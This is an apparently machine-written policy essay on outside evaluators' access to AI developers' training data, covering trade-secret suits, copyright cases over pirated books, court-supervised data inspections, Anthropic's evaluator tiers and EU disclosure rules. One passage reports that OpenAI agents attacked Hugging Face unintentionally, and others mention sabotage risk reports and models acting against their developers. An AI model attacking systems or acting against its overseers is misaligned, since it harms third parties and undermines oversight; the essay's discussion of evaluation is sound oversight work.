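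In a January 2026 paper on evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that someone who evaluates several AI companies could unintentionally pass on know-how. They think leaks are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries could probably manage the risk. These include accounts that expire after the evaluation, access to only the information each person needs, and supervised reading rooms, though an evaluator could still remember a number they had seen.

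Developers worry that departing staff will take confidential knowledge with them. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growth in trade secret lawsuits to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protections for AI. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that employees who left to join OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026. South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal secrets about its Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so.

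Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026. OpenAI countersued in November, alleging that Apple learned about OpenAI's plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months there. The dispute is about consumer devices, not training data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

The xAI ruling supports the developers' view that preventing a leak is better than suing afterwards, since a company may be unable to prove what a rival knew. However, these cases involve employees who joined a competitor, and none involves an outside evaluator.

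Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without learning how it was trained. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, which serve as ready-made post-training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when companies use it on their own models, but says these campaigns broke its terms of service. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that, by October, new defences had cut the data such campaigns collected by around 90 to 99 percent.

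These campaigns show how far rivals will go to save on development. They used a product that anyone can sign up for, so giving evaluators access to training data would not make such campaigns easier. As defences against distillation improve, though, rivals may have more reason to seek the data recipe itself and to hire evaluators who have seen it.

American banking law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the government. A similar rule could keep evaluators who have seen a developer's data recipe from joining a competitor until much of what they remember is out of date. A private contract might not be able to impose this rule, because California, where METR is based, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

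## Copyright and other legal liability

An evaluator who has seen a developer's training data could help a competitor or someone who wants to sue the developer. Most of the text in a typical pretraining corpus is under copyright, and court records show that some developers took books from pirate sites. Developers seldom mention lawsuits when they explain why they keep their data private, so outsiders have had to guess how much the fear of being sued affects that decision.

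### What is known about motive

In a 2024 report supported by Mozilla, Harrington and Vermeulen list copyright claims among the legal risks that discourage developers from sharing training data, along with concerns about reputation and competition. They note that OpenAI, Google and Midjourney were already facing such claims. They add that a developer could be liable under criminal and online safety laws if a dataset contains child sexual abuse material or terrorist content. A dataset's makers can include such material without knowing it, as happened with the abuse images in LAION-5B.

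Harrington and Vermeulen relied on public documents and interviews with outside researchers, and did not interview the people at the companies who make these decisions. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) suggest a more damaging motive in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*: some developers may risk revealing that they knowingly trained on illegally collected data. They do not name any company.

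The lawsuits are documented, and so is some developers' use of pirated books. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for saying so little about GPT-4's data. Developers may also refuse evaluators access to avoid being sued, which is a reasonable inference. The lack of public statements to that effect is weak evidence against it, because a company's opponents could quote such an admission in court.

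### The suits that followed Books3

Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site called Bibliotik. A programmer, Shawn Presser, put it online in 2020. EleutherAI included it in the Pile, and Meta named it in its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model.

That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, citing the paper as evidence that the company had copied their books. Over the next few months, The Atlantic identified the authors in Books3 and published a tool that let writers search for their own work. Authors later sued Bloomberg, NVIDIA, Databricks and Apple, among others, over models allegedly trained on the collection.

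Meta's paper on Llama 2, also from July 2023, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The Silverman suit was filed eleven days before Llama 2 came out, so it probably doesn't explain the vaguer wording. But any company lawyer who compared the two papers could see that the vaguer one was safer to publish.

Naming Books3 as a source of training data led authors to sue Meta, but the suit has not led to a ruling that the training was illegal. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. He thought that training on copyrighted books would often be unlawful, but that these authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's training harmed the market for their books.

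### Anthropic's library of pirated books

A lawsuit can reveal far more than the disclosure that prompted it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in August 2024, relying on Anthropic's acknowledged use of the Pile. They then learned much more through discovery, the stage when each side has to give the other its evidence.

According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis later that year, and at least two million from a similar site in 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

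Judge Alsup considered the training separately from the stored library, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. He held that training on the books was fair use, as was scanning the ones Anthropic had bought. He also held that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent central library was not fair use, and he ordered a trial over them. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, puts the number of pirated books at more than seven million.

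American law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of any actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Roughly 480,000 books qualified for the case, so the most Anthropic could have owed was about

480,000 × $150,000 = $72 billion.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a copyright lawsuit. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

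Anthropic's liability came from how it acquired and kept the books, which a line in a list of sources can reveal. An evaluator looking for virology papers or leaked test questions needs to search the text but usually doesn't need to know where the developer downloaded it. A developer could allow searches of its corpus while withholding records of how it acquired each part. This would work less well for an evaluator looking for poisoned documents, who needs to know which sites they came from.

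### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

American courts still haven't settled whether training on copyrighted work is lawful (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The most closely watched decision is before Judge Stein, who is handling the New York Times case together with about a dozen others. In September, the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

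The publishers in that litigation claim 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. If OpenAI lost on every one and paid only the minimum for each, it would owe $8.1 billion. The total could be much lower because some works may not qualify for these awards and a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer in September. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on editorial material from a competitor, Westlaw, and the court held that this wasn't fair use (TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial...*). The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to try the same reasoning in cases about chatbots, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

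In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counts eight AI copyright cases filed that month. In October, Canadian news publishers filed a suit accusing Anthropic of getting around technical protections, so a developer may also have to defend how its crawler behaved. Even a developer that believes it has obeyed the law can't be sure a court will agree.

### How an evaluator's notes could reach a courtroom

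An evaluator checking a corpus for hazardous biology might see the name of a pirate library in a list of sources, write it in her notes and mention it in a message to a colleague. If novelists sue the developer a year later, their lawyers could find out about the evaluation and send her a subpoena, a demand for documents that a court can enforce even against someone who isn't part of the lawsuit. She could object, and a judge would weigh how useful the notes are against the burden on her, but if she lost, the novelists would get the notes.

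A confidentiality agreement between the evaluator and the developer wouldn't prevent this, because it can't override a court order, and such agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires. The developer might persuade the judge to let only the novelists' lawyers see the notes. That would keep the notes from competitors and newspapers, but the developer is worried about the lawyers seeing them.

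Legal privilege, which lets a party withhold some material from its opponent in a lawsuit, might help in a few cases. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects work done to prepare for a lawsuit. A developer could have its lawyers hire the evaluator to help them advise the company. But an evaluator who works for the developer's lawyers is hardly independent, and the developer could lose the protection if the findings were published. Facts are never privileged, so the developer would still have to answer questions about where it got the books it trained on.

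Two older cases suggest how judges might treat an independent evaluator's records. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's papers from its audit of an oil company. The Supreme Court refused to give them the protection a lawyer's papers get, partly because an independent auditor owes a duty to the public. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), Microsoft wanted notes and recordings from two business professors' interviews with employees of its rival Netscape, which they had conducted for a book. An appeals court let the professors keep them confidential, partly because Microsoft could question Netscape's employees itself. A safety evaluator resembles both the auditor and the professors, so it is hard to predict whether a court would protect its records.

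There is no well-known case of a copyright plaintiff getting a safety evaluator's notes, but judges do order companies to hand over personal documents. In March 2026, OpenAI had to give parts of its president's journal to the newspapers and authors suing it, Bloomberg Law reported.

The notes would often add little, since the novelists could demand the source list directly from the developer. They would matter more if the developer no longer had the list. The authors suing OpenAI planned to accuse it of destroying data related to books, according to a footnote in a July motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the group of news organisations that includes the Times.

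An evaluator's notes can show when a developer learned of a problem. If an evaluator reports that a corpus contains pirated books and the developer keeps using them, the developer will have trouble later arguing that the infringement was innocent. The maximum award per book then rises from $30,000 to $150,000. A developer worried about this has a reason to avoid finding out what is in its data, which is bad for both safety and authors.

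### How courts let outsiders inspect training data

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI have had more access to its training data than safety evaluators normally get. OpenAI made the first such access agreement with a group of authors that included Sarah Silverman, and Futurism described it as the first time the company had let outsiders view the data. A California magistrate judge adopted the agreed access rules in autumn 2024 (Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024)).

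On October 4, 2024, Judge Wang of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved similar rules for the newspapers in a *Stipulation and Order*. The newspapers' lawyers and experts could inspect the data at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or another secure place of its choosing. The newspapers had to give OpenAI each person's name five business days ahead. Each person had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and had to show photo identification and sign a log on every visit.

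Inside the room they used a secured laptop connected to a computer that held the data. They could search the data during office hours and, with notice, leave programs running day and night. To use their own software, they had to own a licence and give OpenAI the program seven days in advance, and OpenAI couldn't unreasonably refuse to install it. They couldn't bring in phones, cameras or storage devices, and OpenAI's staff could watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copied anything.

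The visitors could type notes on a separate computer but couldn't copy any training data into them. They could record the number of matches for a search, file sizes, and the names or types of files. If they needed an extract for a court filing, they put it in a special folder, and OpenAI had seven business days to hand it over or object. Wang would settle any dispute the two sides couldn't resolve.

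In March 2025, a second *Stipulation and Order* (2025) from the same court applied nearly identical rules to the post-training data that Microsoft held for OpenAI's models, so the arrangement isn't limited to huge collections of web pages.

### What went wrong in the inspection room

The two sides gave Wang very different accounts in a joint letter of November 1, 2024. The News Plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, some lasting hours. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. They had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of their articles, but didn't know how many more there were.

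OpenAI replied that the newspapers' consultants had overwhelmed the system with badly written searches, and that the trouble stopped once the consultants managed its resources properly. It also accused them of requesting hundreds of irrelevant programs, including some for editing audio and some that didn't exist. It said other groups of plaintiffs had inspected the data without such problems.

The size of the data, which OpenAI put at several hundred terabytes, was part of the difficulty. Reading 300 terabytes once at one gigabyte per second takes about three and a half days, so an interruption can waste a lot of work.

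Two weeks later, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the two virtual machines they were using. MediaPost reported that the newspapers had "no reason to believe" this was deliberate. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers couldn't rely on it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, they had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were lost.

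The newspapers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. Wang had set up the inspections after OpenAI's lawyers told her in September 2024 that the company didn't have tools to search the datasets efficiently. If the newspapers are right that OpenAI had already run a project called Giraffe to search the data for their work, much of the time in the inspection room was unnecessary.

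### Could safety evaluators use the same rules?

The court's rules answer many of the objections to letting evaluators examine training data. The data stays with the developer, every visitor is named on a list, and visitors' notes can contain results but no documents. An evaluator could learn from those results alone how many files match known abuse images, or what share of a benchmark's questions are in the corpus.

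A few of the court's rules would need to change for evaluators. Handing over software a week ahead may reveal which tests an evaluator plans to run and give the developer time to prepare. The developer could instead agree to let a neutral technician check the software for security. Evaluators would also need permission to publish their conclusions, because the rules treat even the notes as highly confidential.

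The lack of a judge is harder to make up for. When a search failed or OpenAI refused a program, the newspapers could complain to Wang, who could punish the company. An invited evaluator can complain only to the developer. The contract could name an independent referee and require the developer to back up the evaluator's work, but a developer that disliked the results could still decline to invite the evaluator again.

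The rules also do little to ease developers' fear of lawsuits, because they were written to help one side gather evidence against the other. They let the newspapers' lawyers save notes on OpenAI's computer without losing the legal protection for work done to prepare a case. A safety evaluator who isn't preparing a case wouldn't have that protection.

### What a legal safe harbour would have to cover

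A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from legal trouble if they follow certain rules. Existing proposals for AI mainly protect researchers from the companies they study. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for such protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the seven developers it looked at fully protected good-faith researchers from account bans or legal action. Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly protected researchers looking for security flaws, but couldn't tell whether any of the six companies they studied did the same for researchers testing safety.

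American hacking law also creates uncertainty for outside researchers. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research, but a company can still sue under the same law. A researcher who tests a model by asking it for forbidden content may only be breaking its terms of service, but can't be certain a court would agree.

Evaluators who examine training data would need legal protection, because they might have to copy copyrighted text to analyse it, or run a check that turns up child sexual abuse images, which are a crime to possess knowingly. The developer would want assurance that showing evaluators a document wouldn't waive any existing legal protection. Above all, it would want the evaluators' notes and reports kept out of private lawsuits.

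Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which Congress passed in 2005, a hospital can report its mistakes to an approved safety organisation, and injured patients generally can't get the report in a lawsuit, though they can still get their medical records. An equivalent law for AI would protect the evaluator's analysis but leave the training data, download records and company emails available to people who sue. Authors like Bartz could still have built the same case against Anthropic under such a law, because their evidence came from the company's own records.

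Congress would have to provide this protection by law. A contract can't provide it, because a contract doesn't bind the authors or the courts. A state law probably couldn't either, since federal courts apply federal rules of privilege in copyright cases.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens after an evaluator tells a developer that its corpus contains stolen books. If the warning could never be used against the developer, the developer could keep using the books at no extra risk, but if it always could, developers would be as reluctant as before to let anyone look. As a compromise, lawmakers could protect a developer only if it removed the books within a fixed time and kept a sealed copy as evidence. But removing the books from the corpus doesn't remove them from a model already trained on them, so lawmakers would also have to decide whether the developer could keep selling that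 model.

Authors have reason to be wary of such a law. Their suits over Books3 began with public information about what companies had trained on, which a confidential evaluation wouldn't give them. Public summaries of training data would be more useful to them, provided the summaries named the sources.

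## What evaluators are now allowed to see and publish

Without a law of this kind, an evaluator's contract with the developer has to address these worries by setting out what the evaluator can see and what it can tell the public. In 2026 some evaluators gained much deeper access to AI companies, but the companies kept a good deal of control over what the evaluators published. It is still unclear whether any of these evaluators can read training data.

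### Editing, approving and redacting

Under the strictest terms, the developer can change the evaluator's text. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under such terms. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR had access to the model, including its reasoning, for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

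Other contracts let the developer decide which evidence becomes public but not what the evaluator concludes from it. METR used this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it flagged deletions only if it judged them relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were deleted without a note.

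METR also gave the companies a "silent exit option", because its work depends on good relations with them. If this let a company withdraw without any public mention, readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

Some redactions make little difference. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato said the organization had left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

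METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again had the full text, including five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. METR also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

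This kind of access doesn't guarantee a favourable review. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### Anthropic's three tiers

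On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced broader terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead show evaluators the information and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, which 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes for Japanese readers:

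| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | A report that Anthropic has approved |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | A report without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require the removal of certain kinds of information, and the evaluator can say whether that was justified |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees, including the training process and safeguards in operation | About the same as in tier 2 |

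METR was the only evaluator in tier 3 when Anthropic made the announcement. Six of its staff received company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to these six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

The contract separates the six from everyone else at METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This is stricter than METR's usual practice of limiting sensitive information to the people on a project, because it applies to a whole team throughout its stay.

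Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property reproduced word for word. Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR keeps the right to state publicly how much access and information it actually received.

Readers therefore depend on METR to complain if Anthropic removes too much. If the redaction categories cover only copied documents and exact figures, METR can explain most of its reasoning in its own words. If they cover any fact a competitor might find useful, tier 3 reports could be almost as bare as those under the older contracts.

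### What the embedded team cannot see

Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information even from METR's team. Its examples are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture, or internal design, of its models.

The first exclusion probably covers users' chats, including any that Anthropic trains on. The exclusion for privileged material would keep the team from reading a lawyer's advice about whether Anthropic could lawfully use a collection of books, but not necessarily from seeing a list of the books, since a plain list isn't legal advice.

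Anthropic explains why it excludes architecture by comparing evaluators to bank examiners, who also work with a company's competitors and might accidentally reveal something confidential. It says architectural details are highly risky to leak and usually have little relevance to assessing risk. If a detail turns out to be highly relevant, Anthropic can share it after explicit internal approval.

The exclusions that 春夏冬 lists don't include training data, but they are only examples, and the terms don't promise access to it either. The comparison with Anthropic's risk assessment team doesn't establish whether evaluators get access, because that team may not be able to open the pretraining corpus itself. Anthropic's description of training information as commercially sensitive also leaves this unclear, because Anthropic gives it as a reason not to publish the information and offers evaluators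 confidential access instead.

Anthropic's reason for withholding architecture would also justify withholding a data mixture, but not practice hacking tasks or an estimate of how much hazardous biology material a filter missed, because both are highly relevant to risk.

### The fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals

Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that, in negotiating such terms, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that evaluators working inside one company would take proprietary information to another.

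This didn't fit well with what the companies had promised in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". The same month, a letter backed by the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedding evaluators at the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

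Anthropic responded to the Reuters report by acknowledging that it approves reports from new evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). This matches tier 1 of the terms Anthropic published two days later. OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

One remedy under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. That would make it harder to copy documents, but it would also show the company which records the evaluators opened, and so what they suspected. Staff might also be less frank in interviews with a colleague listening.

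The negotiators also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would harm an evaluation less, but it could have significant drawbacks in such a small field. An evaluator who has worked at several companies can notice when one of them has skipped a precaution the others take. The rule also wouldn't stop evaluators from moving to a rival afterwards.

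Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. An assessment METR published three weeks later was a clear example.

### METR's eleven weeks of access at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much AI itself was contributing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees.

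METR called its access "unprecedented". According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each domain, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also saw forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The list covers information about training but not the training data itself, which METR would hardly have needed for this question.

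Anthropic could also decline individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

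The wide range makes the rest of the evidence more important. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR lists what it saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

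Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that withholding them made METR's work harder to check, but argued that they were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

This is a stronger version of the trade-secret argument than developers usually make about a pretraining corpus. Suppose a company's progress depended mainly on how quickly it could build difficult practice tasks. A rival that learned this would know where to spend its money, while a government would have a better idea of how long the acceleration could last and whether limiting some resource could slow it. METR's right to publish its conclusions doesn't resolve the conflict between keeping this fact from rivals and sharing it with governments.

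### What readers have to take on trust

Readers of the assessment can examine the public benchmark scores and METR's reasoning about them, but they can't check whether the hidden measurements support a figure of two better than 1.3. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR at least had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The contract for METR's embedded team limits redactions to agreed categories. It isn't clear that such a limit would have produced a fuller assessment, because details of algorithms and bottlenecks might fall into one of those categories.

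An outsider who has read the private version of a document can correct a misleading impression in the public one. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had boosted its research by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

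The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. Without the private report, an outsider would have had much less reason to question the company's position.

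On October 20, METR published a review of another part of the August report, about models acting against their developers' wishes. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says that Anthropic's comments didn't change the conclusions. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had removed from its own report. After seeing private examples of past misbehaviour, METR thought that some of the risks were higher than the public version suggested.

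Evaluators also depend on the company's continued cooperation. Partway through the eleven-week assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division, and it disclosed that the check had been dropped.

METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a good reason not to leave such criticism entirely to evaluators.

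### A parliamentary committee asks for the full version

The British House of Commons committee on business, science and trade asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4, 2026. It said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could speed up other AI developers' work.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). Byrne accepted that there was a case for not making the material public, but argued that this was no reason to keep it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning also added to the concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He gave the company until December 11 to provide a confidential copy.

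Byrne's argument answers Anthropic's stated reason well. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR, so it evidently believed that some outsiders could keep it secret. Anthropic could reply that METR is bound by a contract and has years of experience with confidential information, while a committee has members from rival parties who answer to voters. In 2018, for example, another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them.

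Anthropic could let members read the assessment in a supervised room without keeping a copy. Members would probably also need METR's help, because much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers are uncertain how to combine it. Without that help, members who read a page of training measurements might be more confident about what it means than the people who produced it.

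Committees in the US Congress have stronger means of getting such documents than a Commons committee, which can formally demand papers but would have trouble enforcing the demand against a company based in California. Mowshowitz, who generally praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigation

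OpenAI has said less about its terms. By mid-October 2026 it had not announced a plan to bring in embedded evaluators, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised Amodei's proposal, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Outsiders have to infer OpenAI's practice from individual projects.

The most revealing case is METR's investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI models had carried out the attack without anyone intending it. The investigators read thousands of logs on company-provided laptops and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

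METR could do useful work in six days because it was investigating a single incident. It titled the result a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Incident logs record what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but are much less likely to show why the agents were inclined to behave that way. If the agents had learned the behaviour from faulty practice tasks, an investigator might need to see those tasks to find out.

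It would be better to find such tasks before a model finishes training, while the developer can still replace them cheaply. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to "watch models take shape in training" (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). There is little public evidence that OpenAI gives outsiders the same opportunity. METR's listed projects include a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an exercise involving OpenAI's internal agents, but METR doesn't describe any of them as testing an OpenAI model during training. By the time of a pre-release test, the developer has already chosen the data and paid for the training, so it may be reluctant to act on problems with either.

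### SecureBio's 110 pages

In July 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio published a trial review of the chapter on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic kept the right to block the review or remove parts of it, according to 春夏冬.

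SecureBio agreed with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Both judged the risk of the model making a catastrophe possible to be very small but not negligible for known chemical and biological weapons, and low but quite uncertain for new kinds of weapons.

METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case read the original records, while SecureBio relied heavily on documents and answers that Anthropic had prepared. SecureBio had more time to think of follow-up questions, which can partly make up for this. It could ask how Anthropic filtered biology papers out of a pretraining corpus, how it tested the filter and how many papers the filter missed. If two answers conflicted, SecureBio could ask again, but only a search of the data itself could confirm the answers.

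SecureBio is reviewing the same subject in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio to a broader arrangement when the review is finished.

### Who pays the evaluator

The right to complain about a redaction is more useful to an evaluator that doesn't need the company's goodwill. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they evaluate or depend on them financially or operationally.

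METR comes fairly close to this. It accepts no payment for its evaluations and no donations from AI companies or their employees. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give METR access to models and free use of them. METR relies on these for its evaluations, research and engineering, so it would still lose a good deal if the companies stopped cooperating.

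The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose as another evaluator in September, has a more ordinary commercial relationship with it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic thinks a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay for evaluations, but neither source exists yet, so it is paying for Accenture's work itself. Accenture has many other clients and could survive without Anthropic, but its staff will know that Anthropic is paying for their work when they decide how strongly to object to a redaction it requests.

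## What the law requires developers to disclose

Unlike a contract with an evaluator, a law applies to developers whether or not they consent. The European Union and California now both require developers to publish a description of their training data, but not the data itself. The rule that comes closest to giving evaluators the data is in a voluntary European code.

### The European Union's public summary

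The EU's AI Act requires every developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what it trained the model on. Developers of open models have to do this too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they fill in. It covers every stage of training, but the amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

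| Kind of data | What the developer publishes | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one | The names of smaller ones |
| Pages it crawled itself | Its crawlers' names, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | All other domains, and individual pages |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | The rightsholders and the datasets |
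| Other private data | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | How much it used, and what users wrote |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it | The instructions those models had |

The developer gives the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under a billion tokens, a billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. The middle range is so wide that Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would go in the same box as a dataset a thousand times smaller. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets, so a rival can't learn from the form what share of a model's data was mathematics.

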